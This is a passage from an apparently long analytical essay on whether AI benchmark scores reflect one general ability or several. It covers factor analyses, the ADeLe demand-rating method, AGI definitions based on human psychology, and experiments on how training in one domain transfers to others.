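| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group | Already passed |
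| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Not measured | None |

The groupings differ from the usual domains. Mathematics at the level of FrontierMath groups with scientific knowledge, and software repair groups with agentic work. The fourth ability may mostly reflect the age of the tests. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have scores only from models released by mid-2024, and most of those models already scored around 90%.

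The forecasts extend the recent trend on each ability linearly, and they come from only six of the ten final runs. The other four runs fitted the data equally well but placed the human groups an average of about 2.7 units lower on the agentic scale. In those four runs, AI is about to pass every human group at agentic work but is still below the average person in fluid intelligence. Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals for the forecast dates extend several years further.

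Where humans fall on the agentic scale is particularly uncertain. The only computer-use test in the lab's list of human results is OSWorld, on which people who did not know the software scored 72.4%. The list includes no expert scores on desktop work or software repair, so the position of experts on this scale must depend heavily on their results in other kinds of test and on the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists. To forecast when AI will overtake experts, we would need to know how much better they are than generalists, which that assumption does not specify.

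The fluid-intelligence forecast has a different weakness. The lab puts science and engineering graduates at 98% on the original ARC-AGI, and several AI entries in ARC Prize's table already score higher. That benchmark can no longer show how far AI has to go, so the forecast now depends on the harder tests.

### Which of the four domains separate

*One Capability or Many?* provides the most direct test for agentic work, because Artificial Analysis ran all twelve benchmarks in a single harness. Its main analysis covers 96 model configurations from July 2026, counting one model at two effort settings as two. The first component explained 79% of the variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 from random data, so parallel analysis supported only one factor. The result was the same after the correction for release date.

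The study then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration. Because these factors correlate, each loading below is one factor's separate contribution and can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Works through typed commands | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Produces professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
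| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SciCode | Writes code for scientific research | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| CritPt | Solves research-level physics problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The study describes the factors as agentic work, academic knowledge, and physics and hard reasoning, but these names fit loosely. AA-Omniscience is a knowledge test but falls under the agentic work factor, perhaps because both reward a model that recognises when it is about to make a mistake. The third factor reflects almost entirely one test, CritPt, on which most models score close to zero, so the factor may be another effect of difficulty.

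The three factors did improve predictions. The study left out each of the four agentic and professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage was statistically clear with linear methods. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, but those methods made larger errors overall.

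Agentic work therefore has the strongest evidence of being partly separate from exam-style tests. The separation appears in Epoch's second component, the lab's four abilities and this exploratory analysis. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Epoch and the lab used much of the same data and all three analyses included many of the same companies' models. The difference is also small, adding only four percentage points to the variance that a single average already explains.

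Coding benchmarks do not form a single group. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro cluster with agentic benchmarks, while SciCode clusters with knowledge exams. A benchmark's format seems to affect its grouping more than whether the answer is a program. Claude's surplus in software engineering could therefore come partly from a more general strength in long tasks with tools.

The boundary between mathematics and knowledge is less clear. The lab's analysis puts FrontierMath and GPQA on the same scale, and MATH and GPQA Diamond form a pair in Krakauer's data. But *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a direction of ability for each of many exam subjects and found that mathematics and physics departed furthest from the general direction. The main pattern among the subjects accounted for 38% of the variation and seemed to reflect quantitative skill. Still, the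 mathematics subjects did not form a neat group. In the second pattern, abstract algebra was on the same side as questions about moral scenarios, and college mathematics was on the opposite side.

Factual recall may be more distinct from mathematical ability than scientific reasoning is. An OpenAI model from March 2026 scores 59% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 46% on SimpleQA Verified, according to Epoch AI, while the Google model in the opening example scores 27% and 74%. Two models can only illustrate this possibility, and larger samples, including the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, still point to one dominant factor. The evidence therefore supports modest specialisms within a general ability much better than four separate capabilities.

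There is less evidence for computer use than for agentic work as a whole. None of the twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* requires a model to operate a desktop by sight, and no desktop test is among the three that best define the lab's agentic scale. Desktop tests group together only in Epoch's borderline second component.

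## Defining capabilities by what tasks demand

Researchers using factor analysis find patterns in the scores and then name the abilities. They can instead define the abilities first and then rate how much of each one a test question demands. The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. It estimates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so adding or removing other models doesn't change the results.

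### Rating the questions

ADeLe describes every question by 18 demands:

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences such as medicine and law, everyday life |
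| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unusual the question is), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks require a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a puzzle built from statements like "all A are B" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. The Sally–Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

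The levels run from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. In principle, the levels allow comparisons between different skills, which correlations do not. A model at level 4 in both natural science and logical reasoning would be about equally exceptional in both by human standards. But Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels on real samples of people.

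The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each demand, it followed a written rubric with three sample questions per level. Five people also rated 900 of the questions, each on a single demand. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. All five had helped write the paper, so outsiders might agree with GPT-4o less often.

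### One question from start to finish

A question in the style of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, might ask how much money a baker takes in by selling 14 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $3 each. A typical GSM8K question rates 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for learning and abstraction, and its other demands are low.

Zhou and colleagues then place a model on the same scales. To measure quantitative reasoning, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for quantitative reasoning. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as the questions get harder. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

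This number is more stable than a percentage score. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, answered 62% of the questions on the natural-science curve correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push the percentage below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

Prediction then consists of comparing abilities with demands. The simplest method that Zhou and colleagues tried turns each gap into a chance of success:

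chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

The table applies it to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. The demands of the Olympiad problem are illustrative, but close to those Zhou and colleagues report for OlymMATH Hard, a set of very difficult contest problems.

| | Model's ability | Baker question: demand | Chance | Olympiad problem: demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
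| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |

The method combines the chances from all the scales into one prediction. One version uses their geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is very low. With only these three scales, the result is 96% for the baker question and 49% for the Olympiad problem. The model actually solved 90.5% of GSM8K and 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, so this shortened calculation ranks the two correctly but greatly overestimates success on the hard problems.

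The profile also shows which ability matters for a given test. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop greatly if it fell to 1.

### How accurate the predictions are

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical classifier for each of 15 models. The classifier uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. Its score, known as AUROC, is the probability that it gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

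The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. The second column of results is for tasks left out of the classifier's training data, and the third is for benchmarks left out entirely.

| Information about each question | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
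| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model on the full text of the questions, and it also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on unseen ones. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks.

The ADeLe Team says on Microsoft's website that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.85. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

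The last row of the table matters most for whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several. For that row, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was. Using this rating alone gives about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the full set of demands gives on familiar tasks, and about four fifths on unseen benchmarks. Much of what makes a question hard for a model is evidently general difficulty. The separate demands add a real but smaller improvement, much as the smaller factors did in the statistical studies.

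### What the benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers intended. They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions demanded that ability at an average level of at least 2 and the levels varied enough (a standard deviation of at least 1). Fifteen of the 20 benchmarks measured none of the abilities their makers named.

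OmniMath, a set of Olympiad problems, did better than most. Its makers intended it to test mathematical reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues translate into four of their demands. It met the standard for two of these, logical reasoning and learning and abstraction, but not for the other two, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences. It also measured two abilities outside its stated purpose, attention and identifying relevant information. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, is supposed to cover reasoning and all five areas of knowledge, but it met the standard only for applied sciences.

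These results partly reflect the standard itself. Zhou and colleagues describe OmniMath's demand for formal science as high, so it must have failed because that demand varied too little. A test on which every problem requires advanced mathematics can still show whether a model knows advanced mathematics, though not exactly how much it knows. A broad exam can fail because its average demand is too low. If a fifth of the questions require level 4 in one subject and the rest require none of it, the average is only 0.8, even though that fifth may test the subject well.

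A single label, such as "reasoning", can cover tests that demand very different mixtures of abilities. The DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, the graduate-level science exam. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH but much more knowledge of natural and applied science. The model lost marks on the two tests for different reasons, which someone who treated both as reasoning tests would miss.

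### Newer models and agents

The 15 models are now old. The strongest, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The collection contains few questions at level 5, so some of the estimated abilities are extrapolated beyond the hardest questions. Testing current models would require harder ones.

ADeLe has not yet helped much with computer use either, because its first version covers only text. It has no scales for interpreting images and does not fully cover navigation. Later work has gone in other directions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, for example, uses ADeLe in research on propensities, or what models tend to do rather than what they can do. The ADeLe Team leaves agents to future versions, which it has invited other researchers to help develop.

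Desktop tasks would also be harder to rate because their demands, unlike those of an exam question, depend partly on what the agent does. An agent that opens the wrong menu has to notice the mistake and undo it, which the original task did not require.

The volume scale could still help explain low scores on computer use. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten simple additions, marked as one question, are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, although they demand no more quantitative reasoning. Similarly, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, makes errors independently and never corrects them would complete only 36% of tasks with 50 steps. Its score would be low because the tasks are long, not because it lacks a separate computer-use ability.

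### Borrowing the list from human psychology

Other researchers have taken their list of abilities from studies of people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks on two abilities and zero on one, long-term memory storage.

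The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has strong support in human data. According to *M3GIA* (2024), the theory groups more than 80 narrow abilities under 16 broad ones, and places a general factor above those because the broad abilities correlate. The list itself comes from factor analysis of people's scores, so the same groupings may not hold for AI models.

The number of abilities is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces Hendrycks and colleagues' ten to two broad components, grouped by function. Weighting the abilities equally is another choice. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would score 90%, which gives little indication of whether it could do a job that depends on the tenth. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also leaves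 out autonomous agency, so a high score would not show that a system can carry out a long task on its own.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a different list. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models' scores.

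Computer use draws on several faculties on this list but is not listed as one itself. Generation includes producing "computer control actions", while reading the screen would fall under perception and keeping to a plan under executive functions. An agent could therefore fail at desktop work because of a weakness in any of these faculties, and a single OSWorld score would not show which.

The framework would measure levels directly. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. If a system beat 95% of people at reasoning but 20% at perception, that would be clear evidence that the two differ in level.

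So far, though, the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google has launched a public competition to create the tests it needs. The researchers also warn that such profiles cannot replace testing a system on the work it will actually do.

### Do separate definitions mean separate abilities?

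Reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities and still rise and fall together across AI models, just as people with long arms usually have long legs. Zhou and colleagues make no assumption about whether the abilities they measure correlate. The mostly low or moderate correlations they report are between the demands of questions, not between the abilities of models.

A list of human abilities may also include some that matter little for machines. Zhou and colleagues say in the 2025 preprint of their paper that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes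 that people lack.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts performance. This is a sensible test, and ADeLe predicted performance better than two rival schemes. Bloom's taxonomy sorts questions by educational goals such as recall and analysis, and the other scheme sorts them by type of practical task. But both predicted worse than the single difficulty rating, so they were weak competition. Zhou and colleagues did not compare ADeLe with Hendrycks and colleagues' list or DeepMind's.

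Accurate predictions can show that questions differ in kind even if models differ only in overall ability. Suppose that every model's knowledge is exactly two levels above its reasoning. Rating questions on both demands would help predict which ones a model gets wrong, because it would start failing reasoning questions at a lower difficulty than knowledge questions. But the models would rank in the same order on both skills.

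The models' profiles are better evidence that abilities vary separately. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, which fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that large models have an extra advantage on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models, including quite small ones, were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, so the small ones were relatively strong at reasoning and weak in knowledge. This suggests the two are at least partly separable, both across models and in training, though the evidence comes from only three model families.

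The ADeLe Team goes further and argues that language models' performance is too uneven for them to have only one to three underlying capabilities. But factor analysis can find that few factors even when each model's performance is uneven, as in the first section's invented table. It describes how models differ from each other, not how one model's results differ from task to task.

The team's argument works better against the stronger claim that a model with a high general score must be good at everything. Unevenness would also count against a single factor if it differed between models, with one weak at mathematics and another equally weak at computer use. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a summary by one of ADeLe's co-authors, mentions systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon. A demand profile that included scales for the skills the game requires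 could reveal such a weakness, even if every model shared it.

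## Why scores rise together

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has proposed two explanations for the general factor. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work and the scores still rise together.

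Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have had broader abilities. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program, was better than any person at go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and went on to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

If scores rise together only because developers invest in improving each benchmark separately, broad progress will continue only as long as that investment does. If the benchmarks instead depend on a shared underlying capability, some of the progress will come without separate investment.

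### Why correlations cannot decide

Suppose that mathematics and computer use have nothing in common, and that every company splits its training budget evenly between them. Companies with larger budgets will build models that are better at both. If budget accounts for 73% of the variance between models in each skill, and luck for the rest, the two skills will correlate at 0.73. A factor analysis would find a general factor, but it would reflect only the developer's budget, which would be the g in the earlier equation, z = a·g + e.

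Burnham accepts that benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but takes Claude's relative strength in agentic work as slight evidence for the contingent one. Companies' heavy spending on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, is a stronger sign of the contingent world. But they might buy the same data in the deep world if training for one industry also improved the model elsewhere.

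Psychologists have faced the same problem for more than a century. Spearman's common function corresponds to the deep world. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold, in which all test scores correlate positively, can arise without a common function. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random sample of them. For an AI model, the elements might be facts, methods of calculation and habits such as checking an answer.

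Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and a coin toss decides whether a model has each one. Each test draws on 730 of them, chosen at random, and a model's score is the number of those 730 that it has. A second test draws on 73% of all elements, so it uses about 533 of the 730 in the first test. The shared elements produce the covariance between the tests, while all 730 contribute to each test's variance:

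r = 533 / 730 = 0.73

More generally, if two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of N elements, then

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N · p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

The overlap varies a little by chance, but with 1,000 elements about 95% of the correlations would lie between 0.71 and 0.75. The formula has the same form as Spearman's, with √p as the loading, so tests that draw on 81% and 64% of the elements correlate at 0.72, just as tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a common factor do. Factor analysis would find a single strong factor, even though no cause in the example is larger than one of the 1,000 elements.

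Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, offers another explanation. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and a model that codes well can check its arithmetic by writing a program. A simplified version with two skills, x and y, is

x = a + c·y

y = b + c·x

where a and b are unrelated starting strengths with equal variance, and c is the help that each skill gives the other. The correlation between the skills is 2c / (1 + c²), which is 0.73 when c is 0.43.

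As Krakauer points out, the general factor is a summary rather than a cause in both theories, but they predict different effects of training. The table shows how much an untrained skill should gain under each theory, relative to the trained one, when the theory is set to produce a correlation of 0.73.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Gain in the untrained skill |
|---|---|---|
| One ability (deep) | The same ability drives both skills | 100% |
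| Sampling | The skills share many elements | 73% |
| Mutualism | Each skill helps the other grow | 43% |
| Separate investment (contingent) | Companies pay for both skills | 0% |

These figures assume that training raises the one ability, adds elements at random from those the trained skill uses, or raises that skill's starting strength. Real training also teaches things that help with only one test, which would lower the first three figures. Still, training a model in one domain and testing it in others can rule out the extremes.

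### Training on mathematics alone

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each right answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

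| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

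Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, including those with no mathematics. Training by imitation raised mathematics scores almost as much but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Whether mathematics and coding improve together therefore depends partly on the training method.

Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choice far more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly affected logical connectives such as "but" and "so", which suggests that the model was learning to reason at greater length while keeping most of what it already knew. They saw a similar pattern in more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains, but the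 ones trained by reinforcement learning did better at transferring them.

Some of the gains probably come from practice in answering questions in the form a test requires. A base model has had little of this practice, and any further training may provide it. The jump in planning scores from 11% to more than 65%, under both methods, may owe as much to this practice as to better planning.

### Which skills benefit from other domains

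In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six domains, using a separate copy of each model for each domain. The domains were mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables, with 3,000 examples from each. They continued each run until accuracy levelled off, partly to reduce the problem of answer formats.

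Scores on mathematics, coding and science tasks improved when models were trained on other domains. Scores on logic, simulation and table tasks improved little unless the training included examples of those tasks. Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier tests such as HumanEval, but raised them considerably less on harder ones such as AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

Cheng and colleagues think that mathematics, code and science gain easily because Qwen had already seen so much of them in its original training text. Reinforcement learning may bring out skills that the model already has. For example, their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, beat its starting version on AIME when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting version caught up when each had 64. This isn't a general rule for mathematics, since the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of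 its starting version on AIME however many attempts both had. On logic puzzles, training enabled the model to solve problems that the starting version could not.

If this explanation is right, easy transfer doesn't show that mathematics and coding are one ability. The developer may have worked on both at an earlier stage, by collecting text about each. All these experiments begin after that stage, so they can't show whether the model acquired its skills together or separately.

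The clearest case of separate skills comes from Cheng and colleagues' comparison of two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The other model, trained on six domains including such puzzles, scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on the puzzles.

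Training in one domain can also lower scores in another. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, while its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. But training on all six domains together worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A company can therefore train a model that does well across domains by mixing its data, whether or not the skills have much in common.

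### Agents and the closest evidence on computer use

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in one of four text environments: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In their early experiments, scores in the unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. This is worse than we would expect in the contingent world, where training on one skill should leave the others unchanged.

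The losses depended on the training environment, but its similarity to the new environment predicted them poorly. Household and laboratory tasks both involve picking up and using objects, yet agents trained on Sokoban did better on the laboratory tasks than agents trained on the household tasks. Liu and colleagues found that training transferred best when the environment gave agents a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Adding irrelevant details to the agents' observations during training improved their performance in unseen environments, and so did letting them reason step by step.

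Larger and newer models score higher. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsers. The model first imitated a stronger model's successful attempts and then trained with reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

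| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | The same kind of office work | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work through typed commands | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain in software repair is the most informative because that test has 731 tasks and differs most from the training. The gain on Terminal-Bench is only two or three tasks.

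Mehta and colleagues also looked at how the model worked on the software repair tasks. It formally tested its changes in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. It repeated lookups less often, and it added about 112 lines of code on average, down from 416. Habits like these help with both spreadsheets and programs, so they resemble Thomson's shared elements more than a rise in overall intelligence.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing computer use. However, the model called each program's functions directly and didn't have to find buttons in an image of a screen. The study therefore provides evidence about office work, but not about operating a desktop by sight.

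Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found similar changes after training Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger open model, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, for example from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding features to software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also improved in two harnesses it had never used in training. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the required tests. After training, it was better at completing tasks, for instance by checking that it had met every requirement.

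Training on one kind of programming task also appears to improve performance on another. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-27B on about 10,300 recorded attempts at software-repository tasks raised its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%.

Both studies by Mehta and colleagues come from Surge AI, which supplies training data and so benefits from evidence that its data has wide effects. Each study reports a single training run. In the office study, the researchers didn't test the two stages of training separately, so some of the gain in coding may come from imitating a stronger model.

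The ECI converts a score p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which allows a rough comparison of gains on tests of different difficulty if the tests have equal slopes. On this scale, the model trained on office tasks gained 1.23 on held-out office tasks and 0.32 on software repair. Huan and colleagues' model trained with reinforcement learning gained 2.13 on AIME 2024 and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench. In both cases, the gain on the untrained skill was about a quarter of the gain on the trained one.

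A quarter is less than we would expect if developers could only raise a single ability, but more than if every skill needed completely separate work. It is compatible with skills sharing elements or helping each other, if some of what models learn is useful on only one test. But these training runs are tiny compared with those at the leading companies. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning on enough different tasks may have passed a threshold beyond which models get better at everything at once.

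### Creativity as an unusual test

To distinguish the two worlds, Burnham also suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that companies haven't trained their models for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the companies have trained their models on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so exceptions could seem more common than they are.

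*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, such as listing ten words that are as different from each other as possible, writing a story, or explaining how to open a jammed desk drawer with a few household objects. The researchers grouped the tasks into six domains, from humour to scientific ideas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance across these domains, and 76.8% after they subtracted the effect of abstract reasoning.

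Creativity also followed performance on more conventional tests:

| Compared with creativity | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | 74 | 0.77 |
| Its index of agentic work | 67 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 57 | 0.62 |
| Analogies between strings of letters | 82 | 0.55 |
| Its mathematics index | 53 | 0.53 |

Companies are unlikely to buy separate training data for metaphors, jokes and household improvisation, so the high correlation with the general index is some evidence of a shared ability. However, the models came out between 2024 and 2026, and the spread of release dates could account for some of the correlation. In the earlier example, two unrelated skills reached a correlation of 0.57 over two years only because both improved. Larger models also scored higher on creativity, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 42 open models whose size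 is known.

The lower correlation with mathematics may reflect a real difference, but it is based on fewer models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Beaty and colleagues also tested two interventions on a smaller set of five creative tasks. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change between the two conditions. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves mathematics scores, so creativity evidently depends on something else as well, even though the same models tend to be good at both.

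### Secret puzzles and rare programming languages

Developers have less opportunity to train models for a secret benchmark. Epoch AI has a set of puzzles like chess puzzles, but from a different game that it hasn't named. Models have improved at these puzzles, although Epoch thinks it unlikely that any company trained them on the game. This is good evidence that reasoning learned elsewhere carries over, at least to short problems with clear rules.

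MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether coding skill depends on familiar programming languages. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, which in some cases is tens of thousands of lines long. It can check its work against a set of visible tests. For Epoch AI's leaderboard, models rebuild 15 programs in two languages each, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer.

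Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56% at rebuilding programs in July 2026. Models do nearly as well in rare programming languages, such as Ada, as in common ones. If developers had to train models separately for each language, Ada should have lagged far behind, since few customers want it. Most of what a model needs to rebuild a program must therefore be shared across languages.

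There are two reasons for caution. The programs are open source, so a model may have seen the original code in training. The Decoder reports that Epoch's first checks suggest memorization wasn't the main reason for the scores, but that Epoch could not rule out some effect. Models may also handle an unfamiliar programming language by working in a familiar one. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* describes strong agents that write Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language. When the researchers forbade this, scores fell sharply.

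Written advice about the method made little difference to weaker agents. Python helper code from a stronger model greatly improved the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored low. Success in a new language can therefore depend on a particular skill in a familiar one, which is closer to mutualism than to a single ability.

### A board game that models couldn't learn

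For a few months, the best evidence against broad transfer came from EBR-bench, which has models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers and take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced the benchmark. In the game, a player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and pursues up to 21 objectives. Epoch chose it because few people know it and it requires little spatial reasoning, so that weak vision would not explain a poor result.

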